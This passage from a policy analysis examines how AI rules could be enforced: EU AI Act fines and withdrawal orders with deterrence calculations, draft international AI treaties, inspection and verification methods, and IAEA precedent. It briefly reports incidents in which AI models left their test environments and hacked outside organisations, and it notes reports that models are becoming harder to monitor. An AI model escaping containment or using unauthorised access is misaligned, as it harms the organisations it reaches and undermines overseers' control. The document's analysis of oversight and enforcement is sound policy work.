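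The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Every investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the matter spends in court. If Company A's breach ended in March 2026 and the Commission sent a request that October, the deadline would move from March 2031 to October 2031, and further requests could move it to as late as March 2036. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period too.

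These periods give the Commission a lot of time. AI developers replace models within months, so by the time the Commission issues a fine, the engineers who ran the test may have left and nobody may be able to reconstruct the system they tested. The Commission's regulation doesn't protect companies from this by setting a deadline for finishing an investigation.

### Blocking a model before the ruling

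In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

An early order of this kind is useful against a dangerous model, since a fine two years later can't undo the damage. But if the finding is wrong, the order costs the company far more than a return visit or a short hold would, and the regulation sets no maximum duration. If Company A earns €10 million a day from European customers, a mistaken two-month order costs it about €600 million.

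Company A might also argue that the Commission lacked the authority to give itself this power. Article 101 required the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining decisions, and an order to take a product off the market goes beyond that. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it demand a withdrawal. It is hard to predict which side a court would take, but the legislature could have avoided the dispute by writing the emergency power into the Act itself.

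### Appeals to the Court of Justice

The Court of Justice of the European Union hears appeals. It has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so judges can cancel, reduce or increase them, whereas in an ordinary review they could only uphold or annul the decision. The risk of an increase probably does little to discourage companies from appealing just to buy time, because EU judges have long had the same power over competition fines and have very rarely used it to raise one.

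The power covers only fines. If Company A challenges an order to withdraw its model, the court checks whether the order was lawful but can't replace it with a milder one. Fines therefore get a more thorough review than withdrawal orders, even though a withdrawal order may hurt the company more.

An appeal to the EU courts doesn't automatically suspend a decision, although a judge can order a suspension. In competition cases, companies often provide a bank guarantee instead of paying the fine while they appeal, which secures the Commission's money and lets the company keep using it in the meantime. AIRA's constitution doesn't specify who holds the money during a dispute. It could easily adopt bank guarantees for fines, but there is no equivalent for a model that has been withdrawn.

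### How much a breach can cost

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For example, the maximum would be €15 million for a company with a turnover of €100 million and €1.5 billion for one with a turnover of €50 billion.

| | Small company | Company A |
|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | €100 million | €50 billion |
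| 3% of turnover | €3 million | €1.5 billion |
| Maximum fine | €15 million | €1.5 billion |
| Maximum fine as a share of turnover | 15% | 3% |
| Expected fine at a 50% chance of the maximum | €7.5 million | €750 million |

The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum is the maximum fine, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. As a share of turnover, the small company's maximum is five times Company A's. Arguably, the largest developers should face the higher share, since they tend to have the most capable models. But the Commission must keep every fine proportionate, so it doesn't have to fine a start-up anywhere close to the maximum.

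A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the company has to pay, F is the size of the fine and G is what it gains from the breach. At a 50% chance, the cap implies that no breach worth more than 1.5% of a large company's annual turnover is deterred by the fine alone. For Company A that is €750 million, or about five and a half days of sales.

Suppose that skipping its containment checks lets Company A release a model a month early and make an extra €1 billion in profit. Even if the Commission always imposed the maximum fine of €1.5 billion, Company A could still expect to profit from the breach. The chance of a fine would have to rise above 67% (€1 billion divided by €1.5 billion) to change that.

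A 50% chance of a fine is already fairly high, because the Commission has to discover the breach, prove it, and go through with a fine that may anger the company's home government. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all three is 51%. If each has a 50% chance, the chance of all three is 12.5%, and Company A's expected fine falls to less than €190 million.

Fast growth weakens the cap further. If Company A's turnover was €50 billion last year and is €150 billion this year, a maximum fine based on last year's figure amounts to 1% of its current turnover.

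Companies care about more than the expected fine, because a ruling could also drive away customers and insurers or help injured parties sue. The calculation also assumes that someone at the company works out the gain from a breach beforehand, but many breaches probably happen because nobody checked.

### Credit for promises

When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, as well as any commitments the company has made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. The main code is a voluntary document in which experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, explain how developers can comply with the Act. The Commission endorsed it in 2025, and most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not (Euronews, 2026).

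Article 101 doesn't specify how much a commitment reduces a fine. If signing the code cut a €1.5 billion fine by a fifth, Company A would save €300 million, but a company that never expects to be fined gains nothing from the reduction. A careful company benefits more from being able to rely on the code to demonstrate that it complies, which should make its dealings with the AI Office shorter and cheaper.

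It isn't obvious that a promise should always count in a company's favour. If Company A signed a commitment to keep its test machines offline and then connected one, the text would allow the Commission to treat the signature as evidence of good faith or as evidence that the company knew exactly what it was supposed to do.

### What a withdrawal order adds

An order to take a model off the European market has no cap. Let q be the chance of such an order and L the profit that the company would lose while the order lasts. The condition becomes

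p × F + q × L > G

If Company A makes €3 billion a year in profit from its European customers, a six-month withdrawal costs it €1.5 billion, the same as the maximum fine. A 20% chance of withdrawal adds €300 million to the expected penalty, bringing the total to €1.05 billion. This is more than the €1 billion Company A would gain by releasing the model a month early, so the early release is no longer profitable.

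The cost of a withdrawal also rises every day until the company fixes the problem, whereas a fine, once paid, leaves it with no further reason to hurry. (Both Article 101 and the procedural regulation mention periodic penalty payments, which would have a similar effect, but neither gives an amount.)

Several things can weaken the threat of withdrawal. Company A could reduce L considerably by offering its customers an older model in the meantime or releasing the successor early. A developer with few European customers would lose little. A withdrawal also hurts European hospitals and software firms that have built the model into their work, so the Commission may hesitate to order one, especially against a widely used model. Companies can presumably anticipate this hesitation.

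### The first inquiries

Like the model behind the Hugging Face hack, an Anthropic model left its test environment in the summer of 2026 and gained access to three outside organisations. The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, two days before its powers began, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The Commission first used the powers in late August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, didn't name the companies.

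By October the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the incidents. Both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting relayed in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). This is a small example of what compulsory powers change, because the office could now object to what the companies had chosen to provide.

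The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the questions, some of which came from the panel. The Commission asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The request for every instance is the most demanding, since it covers incidents that may be unknown outside the companies, and an incomplete answer is itself grounds for a fine.

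On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If it opened proceedings, the Commission would still have to send preliminary findings and consider the companies' answers before ruling, and it could close the cases without a fine.

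### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. This exemption is meant to let researchers experiment without filing paperwork for every prototype. Lawyers have argued since October that the exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's jurisdiction. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiries as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape at all.

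On 9 October, Commissioner Virkkunen said the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

The Commission could support that position by focusing on the companies' risk assessments rather than the tests themselves. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act helps support this approach because it requires providers of the most advanced models to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That requirement would achieve little if everything before release were exempt.

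Another route is to argue that the models were already in use. Developers often use a model inside the company, for example to write code, long before customers can buy it. Apollo Research argues that the Act covers such internal deployment unless the company developed and deployed the model solely for scientific research and development. But Apollo also calls this an open question and notes that some other laws explicitly mention internal deployment, while the AI Act does not.

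The third argument looks like the weakest. It holds that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent that hacked another company was operating in those conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and neither company set out to do that.

The exemption for work before release may also depend on which model the company was testing. It wouldn't obviously cover tests of a model that the company already sold in Europe.

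The risk-assessment argument seems the most likely to succeed, but it works best when the company later sells the model. If a developer builds a dangerous model, loses control of it in a test and never releases it, the developer may not legally be a provider, and there may be no duty to enforce. The organisation that the agent hacked would suffer the same damage as if the model had been sold. An international body could avoid this problem with a rule that applies from the start of training, but it would then have to inspect a lot of ordinary research.

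The companies could also object that the Commission had no power to fine them when the incidents happened. Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the power to fine them began on 2 August 2026, after both incidents. The Commission might get around this objection by showing that poor risk assessment continued after 2 August, but this would again shift the case from the escapes to the companies' general practices.

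### Forty people and a lot of models

Even some of the Commission's allies consider it too slow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such a fast-changing technology. Uuk summarises his remarks, along with New York Times reporting that limited staff and money have hampered enforcement and that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. Agence Europe, a news service on EU affairs, also reports 40 people in the unit, out of 140 in the whole office.

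Virkkunen said in a written answer, reported by Agence Europe, that the EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission's technology department and its cybersecurity unit. She added that requests for information and access to models would become mandatory in August. The Commission says it appoints the Scientific Panel's 60 experts, most of them academics, for renewable two-year terms. They advise the office alongside other work, so they aren't equivalent to 60 more inspectors.

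The complaint about the Commission's pace is only partly fair. The Commission sent its first requests within a month of getting its powers, and a formal case in December or January would follow the incidents by about half a year, which is quick by the standards of EU competition law. But developers can release several models in that time, so the company may have already retired the model that escaped by the time the Commission orders changes to it.

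The staffing complaint is more serious because of what the staff have to check. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, such as how much computing power a company used and how its models scored in tests. Uuk reports that they also asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Forty people can read the companies' answers, but they are less likely to be able to repeat the tests for every advanced model on the market, even with outside experts.

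The Commission would face political pressure even with more staff. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, The Next Web reported. A fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could bring the same response, and the Commission has to consider the European exporters outside the AI industry that tariffs would hurt. For Company A, such a threat from its home government lowers p, the chance that it ever has to pay.

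## Draft treaties for an international AI agency

The European Commission can fine only companies that do business in Europe, and a company's home government can threaten to retaliate. A treaty would deal with both problems by binding the governments themselves. Several researchers have drafted such a treaty or outlined the agency it would create, but they explain how to catch violators in far more detail than how to punish them.

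The fullest text is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The drafters say that they aren't policymakers or well versed in international law, and that their numbers are guesses. Beyond auditing, they want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

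The draft therefore bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that many. Under this limit, Company A couldn't train a new frontier model. But an agency with much milder rules would still need someone to inspect companies, rule on violations and impose penalties, so the draft's institutions are relevant even to people who reject its aim.

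### Fifteen states and a secretariat

The draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs, modelled on the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Every member state has one vote in the Conference of the Parties, which meets at least once a year. An Executive Council of 15 states rules on violations. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General does the monitoring.

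The United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and France have permanent seats on the council. They also have permanent seats on the UN Security Council, but this draft doesn't give them the veto they have there. The council seeks consensus for 24 hours and then decides by simple majority. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to rule against the United States or China. Either country seems unlikely to sign a treaty that allows this. The draft also doesn't require a council member to step aside when the council considers a case about that member.

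The treaty only weakly separates writing rules from applying them, because the same body can lower a limit and then decide who exceeded it. The conference adopts the technical annexes, but only on the council's recommendation. The Director-General can change urgent limits, including the size at which a training run is banned, with immediate effect for 30 days, after which the council must approve the change.

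The advantage is speed, since a Director-General who learned that smaller runs had become dangerous could act that day, while AIRA's committee would have to wait for an assembly. Applying new limits only to later runs would remove most of the unfairness, and the agency could still use its separate power to pause a worrying run already in progress.

### What states must declare

Member states must declare every group of connected AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Each state has 120 days to register its chips, must update the register at least every 90 days, and must give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

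States must also report training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and hand over the training code. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead, but the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes. A state can complain to the Director-General or the council about excessive delay, but Company A can't, because only states have standing under the treaty.

Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously, using cameras, measuring power use and rerunning declared work. If the agency couldn't establish that chips were doing only permitted work, their owner would have to switch them off. This would put the burden of proof on the owner, who could lose the use of an expensive data centre even if it had broken no rule.

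The draft provides for "challenge inspections" of suspected undeclared activity. A majority of the council must approve each one, and the inspected state then has 24 hours to open the site. Both the inspected state and the requesting state must approve the inspectors, which could cause delay unless they agree on a list beforehand, as the draft intends. The agency can carry out at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country, unless the council changes the limit.

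### From a complaint to a ruling

A state that suspects another of a breach first asks it for an explanation. The other state has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the council can gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and decide whether a violation occurred. It can then demand extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

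The draft sets no standard of proof or deadline for this decision. The commentary mentions the International Court of Justice, but the dispute article gives the accused state no right to appeal there.

If Company A carried out a banned training run, its home state would be accused of the violation and would have to stop the run and deal with Company A under its own law. For banned research, the draft requires national penalties that are proportionate and strong enough to deter, but it doesn't set amounts. A government that wanted to protect Company A could fine it lightly and argue that it had met its obligation.

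### Force before a ruling

Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member may take them against any state, including one that never joined the treaty, if it has "credible evidence" that the state is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty or is about to do so. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the member must first try milder measures, such as sanctions. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

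So the heaviest penalty in the treaty doesn't require a ruling. The drafters hope their fast dispute procedure will persuade states to wait for one. They also argue that states will act in self-defence whatever a treaty says, so it is better to set out when force is acceptable. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 without any such clause, which lends this argument some support. But if a state bombs the wrong building, a later review can't reverse the damage.

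Giving every member this right also makes mistakes more likely. Suppose five states are capable of a strike, and each has a 1% chance per year of wrongly concluding that one is necessary. The chance of at least one mistaken strike within ten years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If three of the five had to agree, the chance would fall to about 0.01%, provided that their errors were independent. Allies who share intelligence tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller, but requiring agreement would probably still be worth the delay in all but the most urgent cases.

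### Safety institutes that can trigger a pause

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a milder Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would allow frontier development until experts find a reason to stop it. It would apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in countries such as the UK and Japan, would set that threshold and examine the models at intervals during development. Accredited private auditors could check each developer's security and risk management. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make sure its development paused.

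Under this procedure, a finding by technical experts leads directly to a penalty without a vote by diplomats, which makes the process faster and leaves less room for political bargaining. But it isn't clear how several institutes would reach a joint decision. Suppose five institutes each wrongly fail 10% of safe models, and their errors are independent. If any one institute can trigger a pause, 41% of safe models will be paused, compared with fewer than 1% if three must agree.

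Both figures assume that the institutes test independently, but they may be unable to. Scholefield and colleagues note that the most sensitive tests may be open only to the institute in the developer's own country, so the others would have to accept its results. Company A would then be judged mainly by its own government's institute.

The burden of proof is also uncertain. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause applies if they determine that it does. Many models would meet neither test, because nobody can yet prove that an advanced model is safe. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations can't certify safety. The treaty could halt almost all frontier development if doubt counts against the developer, but might halt very little if doubt counts in the developer's favour.

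Scholefield and colleagues give member states the final responsibility for enforcement, including pauses. They don't set a penalty for a state that fails to act, as Company A's government would if it ignored the institutes.

### Withholding chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests restricting chip exports to non-compliant states, a penalty well short of force. An International AI Agency would develop common safety standards, audit companies and data centres against them, and help spread the benefits of AI. (A rival plan would certify whole countries instead.) Under a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states with a ruling of compliance. A state that later met the standards could buy chips again.

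The agency would start with easy checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Remote monitoring would come next, followed by trial inspections of the largest data centres. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The proposal describes the standards and audits more fully than the compliance ruling, and leaves open who would declare a state compliant, by what vote, and whether the state could appeal.

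Losing access to new chips would hurt a country gradually. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that isn't an official UN position, the computing power used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. If that trend continues, a country that has just enough chips for a frontier training run when it loses access will have half of what it needs after six months, a quarter after a year and a sixteenth after two years. The penalty therefore can't stop a dangerous run that has already begun, but it would matter a great deal to a government that wanted to compete for the next decade.

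It would also need only a few states to cooperate. Belfield points out that many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, and that the key suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

The threat of being denied chips would do little to deter the two most important countries, the United States and China. It is hard to imagine Taiwan refusing chips to American developers because an agency had ruled against the United States. China already faced American export controls when Belfield wrote, and Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin without China. The agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the export controls did not. The threat would be much more serious for countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import their chips, and Belfield accepts that they might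 resent it.

The penalty would also affect organizations that had nothing to do with the breach. If Company A broke the rules and its government did nothing, universities and hospitals in the same country would lose access to new chips as well. Their complaints might push the government to discipline Company A.

### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a country's declared large-scale computing follows the rules, and that the country isn't doing any it hasn't declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers how to locate chips, rule out large training runs and confirm test results.

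Counting chips is the easiest part. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. A less intrusive method would have each chip report its location, which a distant server could check by timing the chip's replies. This would probably require more secure chips.

A declared training run is harder to check, because working chips look much the same whatever they are computing. In one approach, similar to financial accounting, the owner keeps a record of every job and inspectors confirm as many entries as they can. The owner then shows that the unconfirmed computing time is too short for a banned run.

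The larger a data centre is, the more of its chip time inspectors must confirm to rule out a banned run. In the draft treaty's example, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, so a banned run of that size would use 3.9% of the month's capacity. Inspectors who confirmed 97% of the chips' time could rule one out for that site and month. With 100,000 chips, they would have to confirm more than 99.6%.

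Inspectors could confirm an entry by repeating part of the job and comparing the results. They would need a computing facility that both sides trusted not to leak the code and data. Scher and Thiergart call for work on such facilities to start early. Baker and colleagues also describe devices that would record the traffic between chips or measure the chips' power use. Engineers could add some of these devices to existing hardware, but they must first solve technical and security problems.

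Whistleblowers and staff interviews can provide evidence without new technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use and say that staff interviews have plenty of precedent, but they find it unclear how effective either would be. The draft treaty goes furthest in protecting whistleblowers. It voids confidentiality agreements that would prevent a report, treats retaliation as a breach of the treaty, and requires members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum.

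Whistleblowing is likely to work best against large projects, and frontier training usually involves a lot of people. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87% when 200 people know and 18% when 20 do. These figures are only a rough guide because colleagues influence one another.

Documents such as safety plans and test reports are also available now, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting can't replace outside checks. These documents are more useful when an inspector can compare them with chip records and interviews.

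| What inspectors want to know | What they could use now | What needs more research |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a declared site holds | Visits, counts, cameras | Secure location reports from the chips |
| Whether a training run matches its declaration | Documents, code reviews, interviews | Trusted facilities for repeat runs, devices that monitor chips |
| Whether a country has undeclared projects | Whistleblowers, national intelligence, sales records | Tracking features inside chips |
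| Whether test results are genuine | Supervised tests with access to the model | Confidential tests that are secure against hostile states |
| Whether the model is safe | Partial evidence from tests | Reliable evaluations, a better understanding of how models work |

Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could prove that a model stayed below a computing limit or a test score without showing that the limit or the test was a good measure of danger. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that even developers can't reliably verify the inner workings of their own models.

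States may therefore have to choose between accepting intrusive inspections now and waiting, possibly for a long time, for more discreet ones. Scher and Thiergart believe physical access can often make up for missing technology, but they say most of the methods they studied need years of research. For the most ambitious hardware, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

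### Detection without punishment

Scher and Thiergart put enforcement outside the scope of their report. Baker and colleagues also concentrate on verification, though they suggest that an agency could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. This focus is reasonable for researchers, since engineers can't test a sanctions policy the way they test a verification tool such as a power meter. However, it gives treaty negotiators very little guidance on how to respond to the six layers of evidence they would have.

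The condition for deterring a company, p × F > G, also applies to states. Better inspections raise p, the chance that a violator is penalized, only if detection leads to a penalty. If the penalty, F, is close to zero, even perfect inspections won't deter a government that expects to gain from a breach. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that great powers would face only minor material consequences and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

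Scholefield and colleagues cite research showing that treaties have worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement mechanisms. A trade penalty could start as a small tariff on AI services from the offending country and rise every month until the country complied. This would fill much of the gap in the draft treaty between demanding more monitoring and launching an air strike.

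The other members could also penalize a violator by disabling its chips. The commentary on the draft treaty mentions chips that would stop working unless several countries regularly approved their use. Withholding approval would be faster than an export ban and far less dangerous than a strike. But existing chips lack this feature, and whoever controlled the approvals would have enormous power over other countries' economies. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses a verification tool for enforcement, which seems the minimum safeguard for such a system.

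### Leaving with a penalty outstanding

A state that expects a heavy penalty can also leave. Finke studied how states might relax or end a treaty limit on training computation, assuming that China and the members of NATO had signed the treaty. The exit terms of the older treaties in the study, which cover weapons, climate and the ozone layer, mostly deal with a single state that wants to leave early. None of those treaties sets conditions for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose.

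Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke chose this notice period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members would need time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. Without such an outsider, Finke wouldn't recommend a withdrawal clause.

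A four-month notice period may suit an honest state with a new rival, but it also lets a violator avoid most of a long penalty. If the agency ordered two years of extra inspections and the state gave notice the same day, the inspections would end after four months. Under the general law of treaties, leaving doesn't cancel obligations that a state has already incurred, so the state would still owe a fine that fell due before its exit. But the agency could no longer inspect the state and would have lost most of its leverage over it.

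The draft treaty makes leaving much harder. A state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment from its territory or destroy them under supervision. After it leaves, other states may still take Protective Actions against it. In theory, these terms stop states from leaving to avoid enforcement, but a government angry enough to leave may also refuse to give up its chips. The remaining members would then have to choose between using force and doing nothing.

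A country's withdrawal from a treaty can stay in dispute for years. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise it as valid. Finke leaves disputed withdrawals outside the scope of the paper.

A better rule might bar a state from completing its withdrawal while a case against it is open. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons similarly keeps a departing state bound until the end of any armed conflict it is involved in. The agency would need a strict deadline for its rulings, or rivals could trap a state in the treaty by filing one complaint after another. The rule also wouldn't stop a state from leaving before anyone noticed its breach.

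### Whether states would sign

Many researchers doubt that states would accept any of this. Scholefield and colleagues summarise their reasons, which include competition between the great powers, different approaches to regulation in the US, China and the EU, and the time it takes to negotiate and ratify treaties. These sceptics recommend voluntary standards and closer cooperation between existing organisations instead.

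Inspections raise particular fears about secrecy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even a data centre's location or number of chips could reveal strategic secrets. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and according to Belfield, American pharmaceutical companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason. Belfield adds that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control agreements during the Cold War.

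Supporters of a treaty reply that rivals can cooperate when they face the same danger. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which governments accepted measures that had seemed unattainable. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

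Whether restraint is rational depends on what each government believes, as a simplified example shows. Two states each choose to race or to hold back. If only one races, it gains W and the other loses W. If both race, neither gains an advantage. Any racing, by one state or both, brings each of them an expected loss of L from a possible catastrophe. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. A state that races can expect qW − L, and a state that holds back can expect −(1 − q)(W + L). Holding back is better if

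q × L > W

If W is 10 and L is 20, a state should hold back when it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too. Inspections could provide that confidence, which is why verification matters so much to supporters of a treaty. But if L is 5, the state should race even if it is certain that its rival won't. Inspections can't change that, because the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is.

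The sceptics are therefore probably right about governments that consider a catastrophe unlikely, though the supporters may be right about others. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty may require the public and policymakers to see the risk differently, and that people may respond only after concrete harm. They recommend that companies report incidents in the meantime. The hacking of Hugging Face was such an incident, yet the governments' call two months later didn't mention penalties.

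## Nuclear inspections and findings of non-compliance at the IAEA

More than 180 states already accept intrusive inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Proposals for an AI agency are usually modeled on the IAEA, which assigns fact-finding, rulings and coercion to three different groups.

IAEA inspectors establish the facts. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, then votes on whether a country has complied. Only the UN Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force in response, and any of its five permanent members can veto either.

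Formal rulings against a state are rare. VCDNP (2022), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance in the agency's history.

### From the inspectors' report to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, sets out the procedure.

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board.
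2. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred. A simple majority of the members voting is enough, and nobody has a veto.
3. The Board calls on the state to correct the problem at once.
4. The Board reports the non-compliance to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
5. If the state doesn't fully correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can impose the agency's own penalties.

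The fourth step is compulsory, since the Board "shall" report. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out that this makes the process automatic in theory. But the Statute sets no deadline, and the Board has twice put off the report after finding Iran in non-compliance.

Each state also signs its own safeguards agreement with the agency, based on the IAEA's template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Under the template, the Board can also act when the agency "is not able to verify" that a state hasn't diverted material, without having to show that it did. The Board can then choose whether to report the state, but must first give it every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance.

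A similar rule would help an AI auditor. If Company A had deleted its network logs for March, auditors might never prove that its test machine was online, but they could rule that they were unable to confirm it was offline. However, the rule would not distinguish a company that kept poor records from one that had destroyed evidence.

States have only weak means of appeal, and they can contest the meaning of a rule more easily than they can overturn the Board's finding that diversion can't be ruled out. Three arbitrators can settle most disputes about a safeguards agreement, but not disputes over that finding. Disputes about the Statute's meaning go to the International Court of Justice.

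States also keep considerable control over the evidence. They can reject individual inspectors, although the Director General can take repeated refusals to the Board. Inspectors may ask only for the minimum information they need, and a state can insist that they read sensitive designs on its own premises. These limits made inspections acceptable to governments with industrial secrets, and AI developers would probably ask for similar limits.

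### Twenty-five kilograms and one month

Inspectors cannot account for every gram of uranium in a country, so the safeguards template sets the narrower goal of "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities". The IAEA has defined both terms numerically.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For uranium, the agency counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. The IAEA safeguards glossary defines highly enriched uranium as containing at least 20% uranium-235.

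The time limits roughly follow conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb components. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency uses these limits to decide how often to inspect.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
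| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The limits are a compromise between safety and cost. The agency estimates that a state could make bomb components from highly enriched uranium metal in 7 to 10 days, so a monthly visit might come too late.

Defining a significant quantity makes the inspectors' job manageable. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2.5 kg of uranium-235 in each. To take a significant quantity, 25 kg, the state must empty ten cans. Inspectors who open 20 cans at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones. To have the same chance of catching the theft of a single can, they would have to open 90.

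Factories that process powders and liquids are harder to check, because small measurement errors add up. Suppose a plant handles 1,000 kg of plutonium between stocktakings and the measurements have a typical error (one standard deviation) of 1%, or 10 kg. If inspectors raised an alarm whenever 8 kg or more seemed to be missing, they would raise a false alarm 21% of the time when nothing was missing, and would catch a theft of exactly 8 kg only half the time. This is one reason the agency also relies on seals and cameras.

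### The agency's own penalties

The Board can cut off the agency's assistance to a state and ask for the return of material and equipment. The General Conference, where every member state has one vote, can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote if the Board recommends it.

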